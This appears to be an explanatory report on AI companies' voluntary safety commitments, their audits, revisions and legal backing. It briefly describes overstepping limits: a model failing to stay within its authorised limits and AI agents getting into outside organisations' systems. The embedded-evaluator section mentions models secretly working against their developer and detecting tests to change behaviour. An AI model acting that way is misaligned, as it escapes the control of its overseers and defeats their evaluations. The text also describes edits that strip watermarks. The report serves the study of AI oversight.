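The Safety Index covers more than promises. The institute collected evidence on 37 indicators for nine companies and gave it to seven independent experts. Each expert graded companies in the areas they knew, on the American scale from 0 (F) to 4.0 (A). The institute averaged the grades within each of six areas, then averaged the areas for an overall score. The table compares these scores with two voluntary promises or schemes. In the G7 reports, which the OECD publishes in full, companies answer a questionnaire about their safety practices.

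| Company | Signed the Seoul commitments | Published a safety framework | Submitted a G7 report | Safety Index score, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2.01 |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | No | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | Yes | No | No | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | No | 0.87 |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | No | 0.65 |
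| DeepSeek | No | No | No | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Yes | No | No | 0.33 |

The top three companies took part in everything, but among the rest, participation did not match scores as consistently. xAI published its framework and still scored below Alibaba Cloud, which had neither signed up nor published a framework. One reason is that the index also covers actual harm. xAI failed that area, and reviewers cited the use of its Grok chatbot to make sexualised images of real people, including children. A company can therefore keep a narrow promise and do badly overall, just as signatories of food codes can comply fully and still advertise a lot of unhealthy food.

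Experts can notice problems that yes-or-no questions wouldn't reveal, but another team can't easily reproduce their judgements. The institute set no fixed weights for the indicators within an area and keeps individual grades confidential. The letter grades also hide how close some results are. The report gives OpenAI's 2.28 as a C in its table but a C+ in its text.

Some indicators have little to do with keeping promises. Companies get credit for answering the institute's own survey and for endorsing a statement that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence. Leaders who oppose a ban lose credit even if they have kept every promise.

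The previous edition, published in December 2025, graded eight companies (Cumming, 2025, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*). Since then the grades of OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek have fallen, while Meta's has risen from D to D+. The institute kept 35 indicators but added one on major safety incidents and one on military use, and a new expert joined the panel. Some of the falls may therefore reflect changes in the index.

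The same problem affects the other main index, which measures transparency. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that companies' average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The companies disclosed least about matters such as their training data. But Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) says that the researchers raised the standard for several of the 100 indicators. They also scored four of the 13 companies for the first time: DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney.

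New companies alone can pull down an average. Suppose that the nine other companies had stayed at 58 and the four newcomers had averaged 20. The new average would be

(9 × 58 + 4 × 20) ÷ 13 = 46.3.

In this invented example, the average falls by almost 12 points although no company has become more secretive. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* acknowledges the change in criteria but reports that individual companies' scores also fell steeply. Meta's went from 60 to 31. The addition of new companies can't explain that fall, though tougher questions might explain some of it.

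Whether Meta appears to have improved depends on which of the three assessments is used. It met two thirds of the White House indicators at the end of 2024, its transparency score fell by nearly half in 2025, and it rose from sixth to fourth place in the Safety Index in 2026. These results are compatible because the assessments measure different things. The transparency index covers matters such as training data, which the White House promises barely mention, while Meta gained credit in the Safety Index for explaining its risks in more detail in its safety framework.

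The White House scoring and the Safety Index agree more closely about the leaders, as both put Anthropic, OpenAI and Google at the top, although in a different order. This is somewhat reassuring, but both rely heavily on what companies publish, so a company that writes good documents will tend to do well in both. The studies also aren't fully separate. Rishi Bommasani worked on both the White House scoring and the transparency index, and Wang and colleagues based their method on an earlier edition of that index.

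### Watermarking, from promise to practice

A watermark is a hidden signal that a company adds to AI-generated content so that a detector can recognise it. In the White House commitments, companies promised "robust" provenance or watermarking for sound and images. They also promised to develop tools for checking whether their own systems had made a piece of content, and to work on common standards.

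In Wang and colleagues' scoring, the 16 companies did better on the promise to mark AI-generated sound and images than on any other, with an average of 92.2%. Fourteen got a full score, but eight of the 16 got it automatically because they did not develop models that produce sound or images. The other eight averaged 83.9%, still the best result for any promise. Apple scored zero, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off date.

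Companies can meet the commitment with either watermarking or provenance data. Many chose Content Credentials, an industry standard for attaching a record of a file's origin to the file. The record is useful while it stays attached, but it can be lost by accident. During hearings on a California bill, industry representatives themselves argued that ordinary compression or conversion of a file can remove its provenance data.

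A watermark embedded in the content should be harder to lose. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday, 2025) tested one scheme from Google and three from Meta. They generated five pieces of text, sound, image and video, and made two edited versions of each. They paraphrased or summarised the text, changed the speed of the sound and video or added noise to them, and compressed the images or added noise to them.

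| Content and scheme | Unedited versions detected | Edited versions detected |
|---|---|---|
| Text (Google's SynthID-Text) | 4 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
| Sound (Meta's AudioSeal) | 5 of 5 | 1 of 10 |
| Images (Meta's PixelSeal) | 5 of 5 | 10 of 10 |
| Video (Meta's VideoSeal) | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |

The results depend on where the researchers set the threshold for detection. PixelSeal and VideoSeal each hide a message of 256 bits (zeros and ones). In content with no watermark, a detector would get about half of the bits right by chance. The chance of getting at least 148 right is below 1%, so the researchers counted a watermark as detected when at least 148 bits (57.8%) were right. Most of the images and videos scored well above this threshold. Unedited texts from Google's text scheme scored much closer to its threshold of 0.52, between 0.505 and 0.527.

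This test was very small and did not examine the products that most people use. The researchers couldn't get detection scores from Google's Gemini, so they used a related open model, and they applied Meta's image and video schemes to other developers' generators. The test therefore can't show how often watermarks survive in practice. It found that some schemes withstand ordinary edits and others don't, a difference that a single yes for "watermarking" would hide. The Safety Index praises Google DeepMind for strong watermark protection, which is compatible with these results because the test did not include Google's schemes for images, sound or video.

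The promises Google and OpenAI made to the White House covered only sound and images. The text results therefore also don't show that Google broke its promise, and OpenAI didn't break its own by holding back a watermark for text. Nemecek and colleagues report that the text watermark OpenAI introduced in 2026 works only in the European Union or for customers who choose it, and that people must apply to use the detector. Detecting watermarks in text from Google's deployed models requires settings that Google provides only to those who apply.

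Companies have some good reasons to restrict access to their watermark detectors. Someone with unrestricted access could keep editing a text until the detector no longer recognised it, or could forge a company's watermark. But restricting access also prevents outsiders from checking how well the watermark works. Companies also have a commercial reason to do little, since one whose watermarks are easy to detect may lose customers to a rival that doesn't mark its output. This is another case of the free-rider problem, which a promise without penalties does little to solve.

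Nemecek and colleagues argue for binding standards, independent testing and penalties, so they have a reason to stress the weaknesses of voluntary watermarking. But they are right that the White House text never defined "robust" and that there is still no agreed test for it. A company can therefore add a watermark that disappears when someone rewrites a paragraph or speeds up a recording, and still say it has kept its commitment.

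## How AI commitments are revised, audited and turned into law

A company that writes its own safety policy can usually rewrite it, and is most tempted to when keeping the policy would delay a profitable model. Fear of bad publicity, a matching promise from a rival, or a law may hold the company to its word. In 2026 Anthropic withdrew its best-known safety pledge, OpenAI held back a model after safety tests, and both companies agreed to let outside evaluators work inside them. Breaking most of these promises still carries no legal penalty, although the European Union and several American states have passed laws that back some of them.

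### A race in which cutting corners pays

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) uses game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others do, to model two developers racing to build a dominant AI product. In each round, a developer either takes safety precautions, which cost c, or skips them and works s times as fast. The two divide each round's market income, b, in proportion to their speed, so they earn the following amounts per round.

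| | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| Safe developer | b/2 − c | b/(s + 1) − c |
| Unsafe developer | sb/(s + 1) | b/2 |

The first developer to finish also wins a large prize, B, which the two share if they tie. A safe developer needs W rounds to finish, while an unsafe one needs only W/s. But an unsafe developer has a disaster with probability r, in which case it loses everything it has earned.

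Han and colleagues mostly use b = 4, c = 1, s = 1.5, W = 100 and B = 10,000, so the prize is far larger than the income along the way. Suppose that the risk of disaster is 50%. If both developers are safe, each earns an average per round of

10,000 ÷ (2 × 100) + 4 ÷ 2 − 1 = 51.

If one of them skips precautions, it finishes first and can expect

0.5 × (1.5 × 10,000 ÷ 100 + 1.5 × 4 ÷ 2.5) = 76.2,

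while its safe rival gets 0.6. If both skip precautions, each can expect 38.5. A developer therefore earns more by cutting corners whatever its rival does, yet both would earn more if both were safe. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

The dilemma arises only at intermediate levels of risk. Two unsafe developers earn more than two safe ones when the risk is below 1 − 1/s, or 33% in this example. A developer that is equally likely to face a safe or an unsafe rival earns more by being safe when the risk is above 1 − 1/(3s), or 78%. Han and colleagues simulate a population of 100 developers that tend to copy whoever earns most, so safety spreads without any help above 78%. Between the two thresholds, unsafe development spreads even though all developers would earn more if they were all safe.

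### Why a promise needs a sanction

Han and colleagues then let each developer offer to take precautions before the race begins, and the agreement stands only if both accept. Some developers refuse, and either cut corners openly or take precautions anyway. Others promise and then cheat. The rest keep the agreement if their rival joins and cut corners if it doesn't, and some of them also punish rivals who cheat.

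In the model, a promise alone changes none of the payoffs. At a 50% risk, a developer that promises and then cheats still expects a payoff of 76.2 and leaves its honest partner with 0.6. The sanction slows down a developer that cheats. In the main examples, the cheat's speed falls from 1.5 to 0.5, half that of an honest developer, so the cheat loses the race.

Punishing a cheat can also slow the honest developer down. If the honest developer loses 0.3 of its speed, it still moves faster than the cheat, but if it loses all its speed, some cheats survive. An outside institution can impose the sanction instead, so that the honest developer doesn't lose speed.

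When the sanction is effective, developers in the model reach the outcome that is best for them as a group at every level of risk. When the risk is low, they make no promise and skip precautions. At intermediate risk, the developers that do best are those that promise to take precautions and punish those that break the promise. A rule that punishes everyone who skips precautions also suppresses risk-taking that benefits developers as a group. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation, and it is their main argument for letting developers choose whether to join.

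In this model, however, "voluntary" means only that a developer may refuse to sign. A developer that signs and then breaks the agreement faces a penalty, and Han and colleagues suggest enforcing the agreement with legal contracts. Companies also chose whether to make the promises to the White House in 2023 and in Seoul in 2024, but they faced no penalty for breaking them. The model gives a reason to expect such promises to fail when keeping them becomes expensive.

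The model also assumes that a partner or institution can see who cheated, which outsiders often can't do with AI developers, and that a disaster hurts only the developer that causes it. At a 10% risk of disaster, two unsafe developers can each expect a payoff of 69.3, compared with 51 if both are safe, so together they gain 36.6. If the public's loss from a disaster would exceed 366 in the same units (36.6 ÷ 0.1), society would be better off with precautions. For dangers such as AI-assisted biological weapons, the range of risks at which skipping precautions benefits everyone could be very small.

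The model also assumes that the race is short, that it has one enormous prize, and that developers meet in pairs. These assumptions are less troubling but still matter. Han and colleagues say their earlier work found similar results with more players. They did not fit the model to data on real companies, so it can show why a sanction matters but not how large the sanction would need to be.

### How Anthropic changed its pledge to pause

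A company can withdraw a promise that carries no sanction, as Anthropic did with part of its safety framework. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. The original 2023 version committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place in time, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. Version 3.0 dropped that pledge in February 2026, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

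The new version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. Anthropic argued that the danger depends on all the leading developers, and that if one paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. It said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

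Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, roughly those that could double the pace of AI progress. The first is when Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor that has or nearly has such a model can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. Anthropic would then delay until its own protections were at least as good. If a competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

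This resembles the strategy of the honest developers in the model, who take precautions only if their rival does. The policy contains no promise to delay when a careless competitor is close behind, which is when a pause would hurt Anthropic most. Anthropic also judges for itself whether the conditions apply, and concedes that it will often lack the information to be sure.

Anthropic's reasoning is plausible, because one company's pause might do little for safety if its rivals carried on. But every developer can make the same argument, and if they all wait for the others, nobody pauses. The old pledge was valuable largely because it did not depend on what competitors did. The argument also suits Anthropic commercially, which is a reason to treat it with caution even if it is right.

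People disagree about how firm that pledge was. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant concedes that an earlier description of such commitments did not explicitly promise a unilateral pause. But the participant thinks it would be strange to read a promise to delay "if needed" as applying only when others delay too.

### Revisions in both directions

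Anthropic published nine versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. Not every revision loosened the rules. Anthropic's public log of the changes (2026) records that version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and to approve the reviewers. Version 3.1 made clear that Anthropic may still pause whenever it thinks it appropriate, even when the policy doesn't require it. The newest version, 3.4 (Anthropic, 2026), still has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

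Other changes made the policy easier to keep. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had finished a set of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months. It argued that rushing made tests worse, which may well be true. In May 2025 it excluded more insiders from the threats that one of its security standards had to withstand. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

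The log helps outsiders follow these changes, and Anthropic deserves credit for publishing its shortfalls. But the board approves changes after consulting the trust, and the policy only requires the company to publish a new version by the day it takes effect. Outsiders may therefore not learn of a weaker promise until it applies.

In 2025, Google also withdrew its commitment not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance, which it had made in 2018 after employees protested against a military project. It cited competition and geopolitics, according to *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, a 2025 essay by Wildeford. He allows that the change may have been justified, but sees a pattern of companies making bold promises under public scrutiny and retreating when their interests shift.

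### A model that OpenAI held back

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised limits in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). Shelving a finished model is expensive in a competitive market, so the decision is better evidence of restraint than a published framework.

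It is much weaker evidence that a commitment caused the restraint. A model that exceeds its authority is also a bad product, and OpenAI could have feared lawsuits, new laws or angry customers. To credit the safety framework, researchers would need internal records showing that OpenAI would have released the model if the framework hadn't existed. They would also need to know about models that companies released despite poor results, because those releases are less likely to make the news.

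AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic also got into outside organisations' systems during 2026, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. These incidents show that the companies' safeguards failed, but they do not measure the effect of any commitment, because nobody knows how many incidents there would have been without the commitments. The number of known incidents also depends on how many tests a company runs, how capable its models are and how readily it discloses failures, so a company that looks hard for problems can appear worse than one that doesn't.

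### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company with access like an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Because embedded evaluators can see how a company trains and uses its models, they could address the main weakness of studies that score companies on published documents.

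In *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had started giving such access to a team from METR, which will publish the results. The team has six people, according to *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, a report by the Italian news site Punto Informatico. They aren't allowed to see users' data, legal material or details of the models' architecture. Anthropic can ask METR to redact information in a few predefined categories, but it can't forbid publication.

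*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the agreements OpenAI signed in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. A six-person team from Apollo will spend four months examining whether models could secretly work against OpenAI's intentions and whether its safeguards would detect this. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results.

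Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but can't request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

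Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's promise. Assessors receive the material each project needs, rather than the general access an employee has. OpenAI presents the programme as meeting its commitments under a later White House accord, and Mowshowitz hopes the programme is a first step. Altman could still honour his original promise, but four months of selected access is narrower than what he pledged.

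Payment is another difficulty. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, though companies provide model access and the tokens (units of usage) needed for testing. Anthropic pays Accenture, the consultancy it named as its first embedded evaluator, and the two already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide reports that several evaluators have signed an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer, which would rule out Accenture. Anthropic's own conditions, which a large consultancy can meet more easily, bar evaluators from owning shares in the company or depending on it.

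Evaluators also need employees to talk to them, and employees who fear dismissal will tell them less. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, and one said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this account.

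Even with full access, evaluators face a problem that factory auditors don't because, as Rost (2026) points out in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, recent models can detect when someone is testing them and change their behaviour. Evaluators may therefore need to study records of ordinary use as well as test results, as Apollo plans to do at OpenAI. Apollo can publish an alarming conclusion, but the published terms give it no power to stop a release.

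### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump described as "self-policing" (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord is one page long, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Each company agreed to monitor its models for dangers such as hacking and help with biological weapons, create an internal team to check these controls, and bring in an independent outsider. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) also lists board oversight.

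The original text left much of the timing open, but the companies met officials on 3 December and agreed on dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they are to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They also "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by 31 January. When the White House announced these deadlines, it was too early to calculate a compliance rate.

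These dates make the accord easier to check than the 2023 promises, since a company either has an auditor on 1 January or doesn't. Outsiders will find it much harder to judge how strict the auditor will be. Each company hires its own auditor, as online platforms do under European law, but under the accord no regulator can fine a company for ignoring the auditor's findings. The nuclear industry's own inspectors, by contrast, are backed by a regulator.

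A credible threat of legislation might make up for the missing penalty. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force. But *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that at the signing, the vice president stressed that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them. Companies that believe him have little reason to do more than the minimum. The accord's coverage is also limited, because its six signatories do not include Microsoft, Amazon or any Chinese developer.

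### Laws that enforce companies' own promises

The European Union's AI Act is a form of co-regulation, in which legal duties back a voluntary code. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations (Ansari, 2026, *Beyond Training*). The developer must then assess and reduce the risks, protect the model and report serious incidents. A code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to do this. Signing is voluntary, and Meta announced that month that it would not sign, but developers that don't sign must still meet the Act's requirements in some other way.

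The European Commission supervises these developers, and the Act gave it the power to fine them from August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including when a company fails to follow its own framework. A commitment that was once voluntary can therefore be enforced for as long as it remains in the framework.

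According to its policy, Anthropic handles the requirements of laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance documents. A company can thus put ambitious goals in one document and commitments it is willing to have a court enforce in another. This is sensible legal practice, but readers need to know which document contains a given promise.

New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, her office announced penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois will require audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). California's law does not require audits.

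The main arrangements compare as follows.

| Arrangement | Who checks or enforces | What the public sees | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own policy | The company, with a roughly yearly outside review of procedures | The policy and redacted risk reports | Lost reputation |
| White House accord | Internal team, hired auditor and board committee | The process for introducing controls | No legal penalty |
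| Embedded evaluators | METR, Apollo and others | Evaluators' reports, with possible redactions | Bad publicity |
| EU AI Act and code | European Commission | Summaries of safety documents, where needed | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| California | Attorney general | Framework, reasons for changes, reports on new models | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, from January 2027 | State authorities | Framework | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |

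For a company with an annual turnover of $20 billion, the European maximum fine is $600 million and the Californian maximum is $1 million per violation. That $1 million is 0.005% of turnover, a smaller share than the fines that Swedish drug companies treated as a minor expense. The company takes in about $385 million a week, so if a breach let it avoid even a short delay, a $1 million fine would deter it only through the publicity and lawsuits that might follow.

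### Whether to keep commitments voluntary

Lawmakers who act early may write the wrong rule. Wildeford argues that voluntary practice lets legislators see what works before they make it compulsory, and points to American environmental reviews that have delayed clean energy projects for years. AI law already has a similar problem. Ansari explains that the threshold in the European Union's AI Act counts only the calculations used in training, although developers can also make a model more capable by having it do more calculations each time someone uses it. A company can change its own policy much faster than the European Union can amend the Act.

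Voluntary practices can also gain legal force without a new statute. If someone sues an AI company for negligence, a court may ask what similar companies do to prevent the same harm. Wildeford therefore expects common safety practices to become a standard that careless developers can be liable for not meeting. This gives companies a reason to keep up with their competitors' safety practices, but if all the leading developers weaken their frameworks, the standard could fall too. Lawsuits also usually come after someone has been harmed.

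The case for binding rules starts from that problem. Wildeford notes that a dam collapse that killed 78 people in 1911 led to Pennsylvania's first dam safety law. Societies often learn from disasters this way, but they can't if the first serious failure is a global catastrophe. Aviation had decades to turn voluntary standards into law, while AI models can change greatly in two or three years. A law that applies to every developer also removes the disadvantage of being more careful than others, which Anthropic gave as its reason for dropping its pledge.

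Anthropic accepts much of this argument. Its policy says the best way to carry out its recommendations for the industry is probably for third parties to govern all relevant developers and decide whether their safety arguments are adequate. This could take the form of national regulation. A company that would have to obey such rules has less reason to exaggerate the need for them, although a leading developer might gain if the rules kept out smaller competitors.

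Rost compared six ways of governing AI and considers voluntary commitments by leading developers the weakest in design, although they are the main way the most capable systems are governed. He rates American regulation of medical devices strong on accountability, partly because the regulator can withdraw a product from sale. These are one researcher's judgements. Most medical devices are also far simpler than a leading AI model, and an AI regulator would need expertise that companies now have and governments often lack.

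California's approach avoids some of that difficulty by letting companies write the details and punishing them if they break their own rules. But it also gives them a reason to promise less, because a company that faces a fine for missing a numerical threshold can replace the number with a vague phrase. The expert reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's index already found few numerical thresholds in companies' frameworks. Legislators could prevent this by setting a minimum standard for the frameworks, but they would then have to decide themselves how much safety is enough.
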